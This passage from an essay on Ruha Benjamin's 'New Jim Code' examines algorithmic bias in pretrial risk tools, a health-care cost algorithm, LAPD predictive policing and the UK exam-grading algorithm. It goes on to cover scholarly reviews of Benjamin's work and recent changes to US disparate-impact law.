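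New York City's own tool estimates whether people will return to court and recommends whether to release them without conditions. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The table combines the paper's results for violent felony charges with recommendation rates from a summary by its publisher, the Data Collaborative for Justice.

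| Violent felony cases | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended unconditional release | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judge granted it when recommended | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail or ordered detention despite the recommendation | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The 17-point gap in release between Black and white defendants shrank to 9 points once the researchers controlled for factors such as criminal history and housing. The tool had already included those factors in its score, so judges were counting them a second time. The researchers could not tell whether judges had looked at the tool's recommendations.

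These results support Mullainathan's view that people can be more biased than a well-designed tool. They also show why fixing a tool may not fix the decisions made with it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges relied less on a risk score over time. According to the study, an algorithm designed to reduce bias in scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use". When judges departed from the algorithm's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

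Repair also requires a definition of fairness, and some definitions conflict. Suppose that police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 30 are rearrested, and 15 in the second, of whom 9 are rearrested. In both groups, 60 percent of the people labeled high-risk are rearrested, so the label is equally reliable. But among people who are never rearrested, the tool wrongly labels 40 percent in the first group (20 of 50) and only 7.5 percent in the second (6 of 80). Among people who are rearrested, it labels 60 percent in the first group high-risk but only 45 percent in the second. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, a tool that wrongly labels some people generally can't make all three of these percentages equal across the groups. ProPublica's finding about Black defendants in Florida was about such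 wrongful labels.

The rearrest figures may be wrong because they depend partly on where officers patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on policing. New York's tool predicts court attendance, so it avoids part of the feedback loop that Benjamin describes.

### The health-care algorithm

Both sides cite the second of Mullainathan's studies as support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Science* in October 2019, examined commercial software that selects patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year without using race, and the hospital treated high predicted cost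 as a sign of high need.

In an invented example, a programme has two places and three candidates. One white patient has four chronic illnesses and will cost $10,000 next year. Another has three and will cost $9,000. A Black patient has four but will cost only $8,000, because she sees fewer specialists. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost gives both places to the white patients, although the Black patient is sicker than one of them. Perfectly accurate predictions would not change this, but ranking patients by illness would give her a place.

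In the real data, the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores reached the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

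To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase measures the size of the disparity and was not achieved by a working replacement. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm was trained to predict total cost and 26.7 percent when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions, still far below 46.5 percent.

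The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. Doctors, who made the final choice for many patients, had corrected far less of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation where the hospital picked at random among patients with similar scores.

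In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in the same issue, Benjamin praises the study for identifying how the disparity arose. Her example is Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman admitted to the segregated ward of Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951. Benjamin imagines a modern risk tool assessing Lacks by the expected cost of her care. Because hospitals have usually spent less on Black patients, the tool underestimates her needs, staff send her home, and she dies of cancer, as the real Lacks did. Benjamin argues that Jim Crow practices supply the data for the New Jim Code in this way.

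Benjamin disagrees with the researchers about causes. They wrote that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system reduces the patients' use of care. Benjamin calls such descriptions passive and "sanitized", and says the cause is racism. She writes that Black patients do not cost less so much as they are "valued less". The researchers mention Black patients' reduced trust, but she points to the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness. Her criticism is a little harsh, because the paper lists direct discrimination among the possible causes and cites research on doctors' views of Black patients' intelligence and pain. Benjamin acknowledges that the paper mentions some of this context.

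In practice, they differ over what to measure next. Obermeyer and colleagues want a better target for predicting patients' needs. Benjamin wants tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk, instead of assessing individuals, so that the public can hold those institutions accountable. Such a tool might publish the $1,801 gap for each hospital and leave the hospital to explain it. The corrected software would direct more sick Black patients to extra care without showing why a hospital had spent less on them. But Benjamin does not ask hospitals to abandon the software, and her argument is compatible with correcting it. Hospitals have a limited number of places for extra care and must choose patients somehow.

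### After the study

New York regulators responded almost immediately. In a letter dated 25 October 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, they told the insurer UnitedHealth to show that its algorithm, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The regulators thus treated refusal as the penalty for failing to repair the algorithm. In December 2019, Mullainathan reported that many health systems had accepted his team's free help in building an unbiased replacement.

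Hospitals in general have been less thorough. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals, 65 percent used AI or predictive models, and 79 percent of those used them to find high-risk outpatients. Only 44 percent of the users had tested models for bias on their own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A year later, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI, according to a data brief from the US health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025). Most of them evaluated models for bias, but fewer evaluated all or most of the models they used. The surveys don't establish how many hospitals still use cost as a stand-in for illness, but they do show that publishing a repair in a leading journal has not made checking routine, which is why Mullainathan wanted a regulator.

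Even after the score is corrected, the hospital has more to do. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) returns to the same algorithm and points out that allocating places equally could still lead to unequal enrolment, because patients have to be reachable, trust the people who contact them, speak the right language and know how to get through the system.

### The case for refusal in Los Angeles

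A more accurate score is not obviously a remedy in predictive policing, because the harm there comes from being selected, not from being overlooked as it was in the hospital.

Operation LASER, the Los Angeles programme built on Palantir's software, ran from 2011 to 2019. Its creators compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours. *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, reports that police gave individuals risk scores for future criminality and targeted those with the highest scores as "chronic offenders". A fifth of the people targeted had no previous arrests or police contact, and nearly half were Black, in a city where Black people are less than a tenth of the population. Police also marked out "LASER zones", where officers looked for people who fitted crime trends as vague as "Black male between ages 18 and 30". The Coalition counts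 six men and boys, all Black or Latino, whom police killed in or around these zones in six months of 2016. These deaths show that an encounter with police there could be fatal, though the count doesn't establish how many people police would have killed without the programme.

The Coalition rejects repairs such as removing people with no record from the list and testing the remaining scores for racial bias, because it believes reform helps surveillance survive. The Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit, had promoted LASER as a model for other cities, and when residents organised against the programme, police cited the endorsement in its defence. LASER ended in April 2019, and the department dropped a second system, PredPol, a year later. In the same month it announced a new framework, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which it said would bring efficiency and accountability. The company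 behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from predictive policing to "Data-Driven Community Policing".

The Coalition's most direct evidence is a set of emails. A month after LASER ended, the law professor Andrew Ferguson suggested to a deputy police chief that "predictive policing 2.0" should focus more on police accountability. He made a similar proposal to a manager at a policing technology company, adding that the product did not need to work differently and would be "just pitched differently". Another reformer, Brian Hofer, was promoting laws that require official approval for police technology. He privately told the department that no proposal had ever been permanently rejected under his model. Two months after Hofer gave a public presentation, the department included his ideas in a request for $213 million in extra funding.

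These examples show that police can use reform to defend or expand a programme. They are weaker evidence for the Coalition's larger claim that reform organisations as a whole serve as counterinsurgency, since an approval law could also stop a purchase that police would otherwise make quietly. Refusal also had limits, since the department went on using data to direct its officers after the campaign ended LASER. The Coalition answers that it wants to abolish policing, not only one of its tools. Someone who rejects that aim still has to ask how officers would choose where to patrol without an algorithm, and whether they would choose more fairly. But police can function without a watch list of people who have never been arrested, whereas a hospital with scarce places has to rank its patients.

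### Judging algorithms by their effects

In *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that data scientists should judge an algorithm by "the impacts it generates in practice". This test could lead to either repair or refusal. His method covers a project's whole life, from choosing a problem to retiring the tool. He contrasts it with algorithmic formalism, his name for the usual focus on mathematical properties such as accuracy.

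Green's early work shows why the difference matters. In Hendrix's interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), Green describes helping to build a model for Memphis that would identify neglected properties for the city to buy, renovate or demolish. The team struggled to get usable data. The system stopped working soon after the team handed over the web platform because the city lacked the staff to maintain it. Memphis also lacked the money to act on the predictions, and a more accurate model would not have solved any of these problems.

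Green's test resembles Benjamin's rule of judging technology by outcomes, and it would count what judges do with a risk score as part of the score's performance. But Green still wants to build technology that protects low-income renters from harassment by landlords, enrols more people in social services and helps movements resist surveillance. The Coalition might accept the last of these, but it objects to "experimenting on our communities", and a test based on real effects can require some experimenting. A harmful tool may be retired only after it has hurt people during the trial, and that risk is easier to accept when failure means a broken website than when it means more police stops.

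Benjamin's recent example of exam grades is harder to classify as a case for repair or refusal. In a lecture in Singapore on 22 November 2026, she discussed the algorithm that British authorities used to grade A-level students who could not sit their exams during the pandemic. Ong (2026) reports in *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI* that students at working-class and more diverse schools received lower grades than wealthier, whiter students. Benjamin said the system reproduced inequities "encoded in the geography of the city or the nation".

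Told this way, the example combines class with race. A penalty attached to a working-class school also affects its white students. Showing a separate racial effect would require comparing students from different ethnic groups who had similar earlier results and attended similar schools. The gap between schools would also have to be compared with the gap in an ordinary exam year, when students at wealthier schools may also get better grades. The example is therefore better evidence that an algorithm can reproduce geographical and class inequality than that this algorithm discriminated by race.

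After the algorithm was refused, universities still had to choose among applicants who had sat no exams. Teachers had already submitted grades for their own students, and after protests in August 2020 the authorities awarded each student the teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher. Teachers can be biased too, but under this rule no student received a lower grade than the algorithm had given.

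## How scholars received the idea and what they dispute

In 2020, *Race After Technology* won the Oliver Cromwell Cox award for anti-racist scholarship from the American Sociological Association's section on racial and ethnic minorities, as well as the Brooklyn Public Library's nonfiction prize. Literary Hub's *Dr. Ruha Benjamin and Ocean Vuong have won* (2020) quotes the library's president, Linda Johnson, praising Benjamin for "exposing the racism coded into our technology". In June 2025 the library invited her back to discuss the book in light of the boom in artificial intelligence, according to its page *Ruha Benjamin Discusses Race After Technology* (2025).

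### What reviewers praised and faulted

In *The Racist Roots of New Technology* (The Nation, June 2020), the critic Stephen Kearse found the book liveliest when Benjamin moves quickly between seemingly unrelated technologies. One is an automatic soap dispenser that fails to detect dark-skinned hands. It detects hands by the near-infrared light they reflect, and skin with more melanin absorbs more of that light. Benjamin accepts this explanation, then asks why the maker chose that sensor and how nobody caught the fault in testing. Kearse admired this kind of questioning, but thought that Benjamin's reliance on other people's research could make the book feel "more like a literature review than a focused thesis".

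Jackson Longworth, reviewing the book for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, welcomed it as an answer to people who treat each embarrassing incident as a one-off and miss the underlying problem.

Luchs's *From biased robots to race as technology* is the most critical of these reviews. Luchs, who studies algorithmic discrimination, praises Benjamin's range and her knowledge of critical race studies, but complains that the many examples often push the theory into footnotes. Benjamin defines a robot as any machine that performs a task, whether people direct it or it runs automatically. Luchs thinks this definition is too loose to explain how any particular technology works, and that it makes machines look like independent agents, although Benjamin rejects the idea that technology drives society by itself.

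Luchs wants critics to study what a machine-learning system does when it classifies someone. Many systems assume that similar people behave alike, an assumption that the media theorist Wendy Chun connects with segregation online. A designer who knew this could try building a system that starts from difference. The health-care algorithm supports Luchs's demand for precision, since its bias came from one technical choice. But the researchers found the bias without knowing much about how the software worked internally.

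### Uses in technical research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, usually explain bias by looking for the stage of a model's production pipeline at which it enters. *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (Elsafoury and Abercrombie, 2023) adds a "Jim Code perspective" to explain why the pipeline contains these sources of bias.

Elsafoury and Abercrombie's treatment of selection bias shows how the pipeline and Jim Code accounts fit together. Grammar-analysis software trained on text by white middle-aged men works less well on other people's writing. A hate-speech detector may flag harmless posts that mention a marginalised group because such mentions were too common in the hateful posts it learned from. In the pipeline account, the cause is unrepresentative data. From the Jim Code perspective, Elsafoury and Abercrombie ask why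 researchers accepted those data, and they blame a lack of social context and a lack of diversity among the researchers. Their full list of causes also includes a lack of creativity, accountability and public awareness.

They conclude that the only way to fix bias in NLP is to address the social problems behind it, with the help of social scientists. That claim is too strong, because a detector retrained on more balanced posts could wrongly flag fewer people even if society stayed the same. Their list of five causes also gives little help in setting priorities, because they blame all five for the field's concentration on English and related languages. They also extend the Jim Code to every marginalised group, which broadens the paper's reach but loosens the concept's connection with the history of Jim Crow.

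Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, calls Benjamin's work influential in sociology but hard to translate into scientific questions, partly because it covers so many kinds of technology. The paper relies instead on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's theory of colour-blind racism, which describes how people justify racial inequality while appearing neutral. Bonilla-Silva identifies four habits of argument:

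- Abstract liberalism invokes principles such as equal opportunity without considering who lacked opportunities before.
- Naturalisation treats inequality, such as segregated housing, as something that simply happens.
- Cultural racism blames inequality on a group's supposed way of life.
- Minimisation admits that racism exists but claims that it no longer matters much.

A team building a risk score might find that police rearrest Black defendants more often than white ones. If the team treats this gap as a plain fact about the two groups, it naturalises the gap. A team that knew the theory would first ask where officers had been patrolling. Watson-Daniels therefore urges researchers to challenge work that ignores racial context, take the experience of minority groups seriously and attend to the continuing effects of past discrimination. Watson-Daniels also cautions that researchers from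 racial minorities are not automatically experts on racism, and that many have trained only in algorithms.

Benjamin judges technology by its outcomes, while Watson-Daniels examines how researchers reason. The theory of colour-blind racism can therefore help researchers ask better questions in a fairness study, but they still need a way to measure what the system does.

### Breadth and evidence

The difficulty that Watson-Daniels describes suggests a wider objection, that a concept covering soap dispensers, search results and prisons may explain too little about any of them. The dispenser failed because of its sensor and careless testing. Google's arrest advertisements followed users' clicks, and California's gang database contained what police officers entered. Knowing that all three are examples of the New Jim Code would not help anyone repair them.

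Benjamin's four forms address part of this objection because they distinguish systems that rank people openly from systems whose designers overlooked some people. Her definition is also narrower than her examples, because it covers only technologies that people regard as more objective or progressive than older discrimination. Credit scores and risk assessments fit it, but a soap dispenser hardly does, because people don't install one to make anything fairer. Applying the definition strictly would exclude some of the book's most memorable cases but make the concept more useful.

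The cases in Benjamin's book also cannot show how common the pattern is, because she chose technologies that had gone wrong, often after journalists had reported on them. A tool that narrows a racial gap is less likely to make the news. To measure how common the pattern is, researchers would need to test a random sample of the systems in use, but private companies have little reason to supply the list from which to draw it.

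Benjamin calls her method "thin description". Luchs explains that Benjamin deliberately holds back detail to oppose technologies built to find out everything about people. This is a good reason to protect the people in her examples but a poor reason not to count products. A better reply is that much of her argument doesn't depend on frequency. One well-documented system is enough to refute the claim that a machine without intentions cannot produce racist results, and one widely sold product can affect millions of people. The objection is stronger against "default discrimination", because "default" implies that discrimination is the usual result when designers ignore race, which a collection of examples cannot establish.

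### How far the Jim Crow analogy carries

Benjamin's term builds on Michelle Alexander's "New Jim Crow", so objections to Alexander's analogy may apply to it too. Forman (2012), a law professor and former public defender who opposes mass incarceration, raises six objections in *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration*, though he credits Alexander with the most persuasive version of the analogy. He argues that the analogy oversimplifies the origins of mass incarceration, overlooks Black support for harsh sentences, and concentrates on drug crime, although drug offenders were only a quarter of prisoners and violent offenders were half. He also argues that it hides class differences among Black Americans, neglects prisoners of other races, and diminishes the particular harms of the old Jim Crow.

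The point about class applies to only some software. Forman observes that mass incarceration affects almost exclusively the most disadvantaged African Americans. A score based on credit or spending could similarly harm poor people of every race and spare some prosperous Black people. But a camera that cannot register dark skin fails Black people of every class. Someone who applies the term "New Jim Code" to both systems still has to find out whom each one harms.

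Forman's points about Black support for harsh policy and about violent crime are relevant to police technology but have little bearing on a hospital's software. Residents who fear crime may want more cameras or patrols, and a theory that presents surveillance as something outsiders impose has to account for them. Opponents of a policing tool also need another way to protect people from violence.

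Two of Forman's objections to the Jim Crow analogy are weaker against Benjamin. He faults the analogy for stressing politicians who exploited racial fears, but her explanation also includes profit, inattention and old data. He also faults it for neglecting groups other than Black people, but her cases include some of them, such as the Latino people in California's gang database.

The comparison with the old Jim Crow is the hardest to defend. The Nation quotes Benjamin likening the soap dispenser to segregated water fountains. Segregation was enforced by law, while someone a dispenser fails to detect can usually find another sink. Her defenders can answer that she is comparing what the two objects reveal about society, not how much harm they do. The analogy best supports the narrower claim that discrimination can continue after openly discriminatory rules are gone, which none of Forman's six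 points refutes.

### Creativity as well as harm

A theory centred on harm can make Black people appear mainly as victims of technology built by others. In *Distributed Blackness* (2020), a study of Black online culture, André Brock instead treats everyday conversation, humour and pleasure on services such as Twitter as worth studying whether or not they serve a political purpose.

Benjamin does make room for invention, and her argument about imagination depends on people being able to want and build something different. Appolition was a Black technologist's idea, and Gaskins's chapter in *Captivating Technology* is about Black creativity. Benjamin also writes about play in the opening of *Race After Technology*. She recalls setting up a chalkboard on her grandmother's porch and giving other children maths problems until they insisted on tag or hide-and-seek, in a neighbourhood where police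 helicopters shook the roof.

This reply only partly succeeds. Most of the inventions Benjamin celebrates help people resist or escape an unjust system, but people also value uses of technology that do neither, such as sharing a joke with friends online. The concept of the New Jim Code can accommodate such pleasures but explains little about them.

### Intent and effect in American law

Benjamin's rule of judging technology by its outcomes resembles disparate impact law, which concerns facially neutral practices that burden one group more than others. *The Constitutionalization of Disparate Impact* explains that the US Constitution allows government action with racially unequal results if no discriminatory purpose motivated it. Protection against unequal effects comes from statutes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964,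 which covers employment, as prohibiting practices that hold back one group without measuring the ability to do the job.

Title VII is more lenient than Benjamin's rule, which has no stated step at which an employer could justify an unequal outcome. Suppose an automated hiring tool accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. Under Title VII, nobody has to prove that the tool's maker intended the gap, but the employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures what the job requires. The applicants can respond that another method would work as well with a smaller gap. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law forbids only unjustified disparities.

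In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order whose stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases, existing settlements and court orders. It also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

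The order mainly argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity rather than equal results. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal numbers has a reason to consider race until the numbers look balanced, so a law against discrimination encourages it. The employer may also abandon useful tests out of the same fear. *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* adds that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than others, so employers have to justify almost all of them. A paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, argues that Congress never put disparate-impact liability into Title VII.

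Burrows replies that Congress reaffirmed it by overwhelming majorities in 1991 and that it protects workers of every race. In a case the EEOC settled in 2021, a trucking company had rejected women because of a test it could not show was related to driving, though many of them had already done the work successfully. The order's supporters have a reasonable point about cost, because proving that a test predicts performance can be more expensive than adjusting the numbers. But when the order calls the presumption of discrimination "near insurmountable", it leaves out the employer's right to show that a requirement fits the job.

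Federal agencies have since withdrawn much of their enforcement. Title VI of the same Act prohibits discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The National Law Review notes that an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Sandoval*, prevents private individuals from taking disparate-impact claims under Title VI to court, so they had depended on agencies to act.

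The administration also turned against disparate-impact claims in employment and credit. In June 2026, government lawyers rejected the EEOC's guidelines on Title VII, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. In their view, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps a valid business purpose, while the challenger must prove that the specific practice caused the gap in outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. That would be especially hard with software, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how it treated other applicants. A second opinion that month concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability (De Kervor and Levine, 2026). The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines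 to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Title VII remains in force. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the June opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. An applicant can still sue over a biased hiring tool but is less likely to get help from federal investigators.

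On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns how people prove discrimination in school admissions. Suppose a group makes up 40 percent of applicants and a new, facially neutral policy cuts its share of places from 60 to 45 percent. The justices will decide whether challengers must show that their group as a whole fell below its share of applicants, which in this example is 40 percent. Appeals courts disagree on this question, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). The case does not directly test Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law. The school board's brief is due on 19 January 2027.
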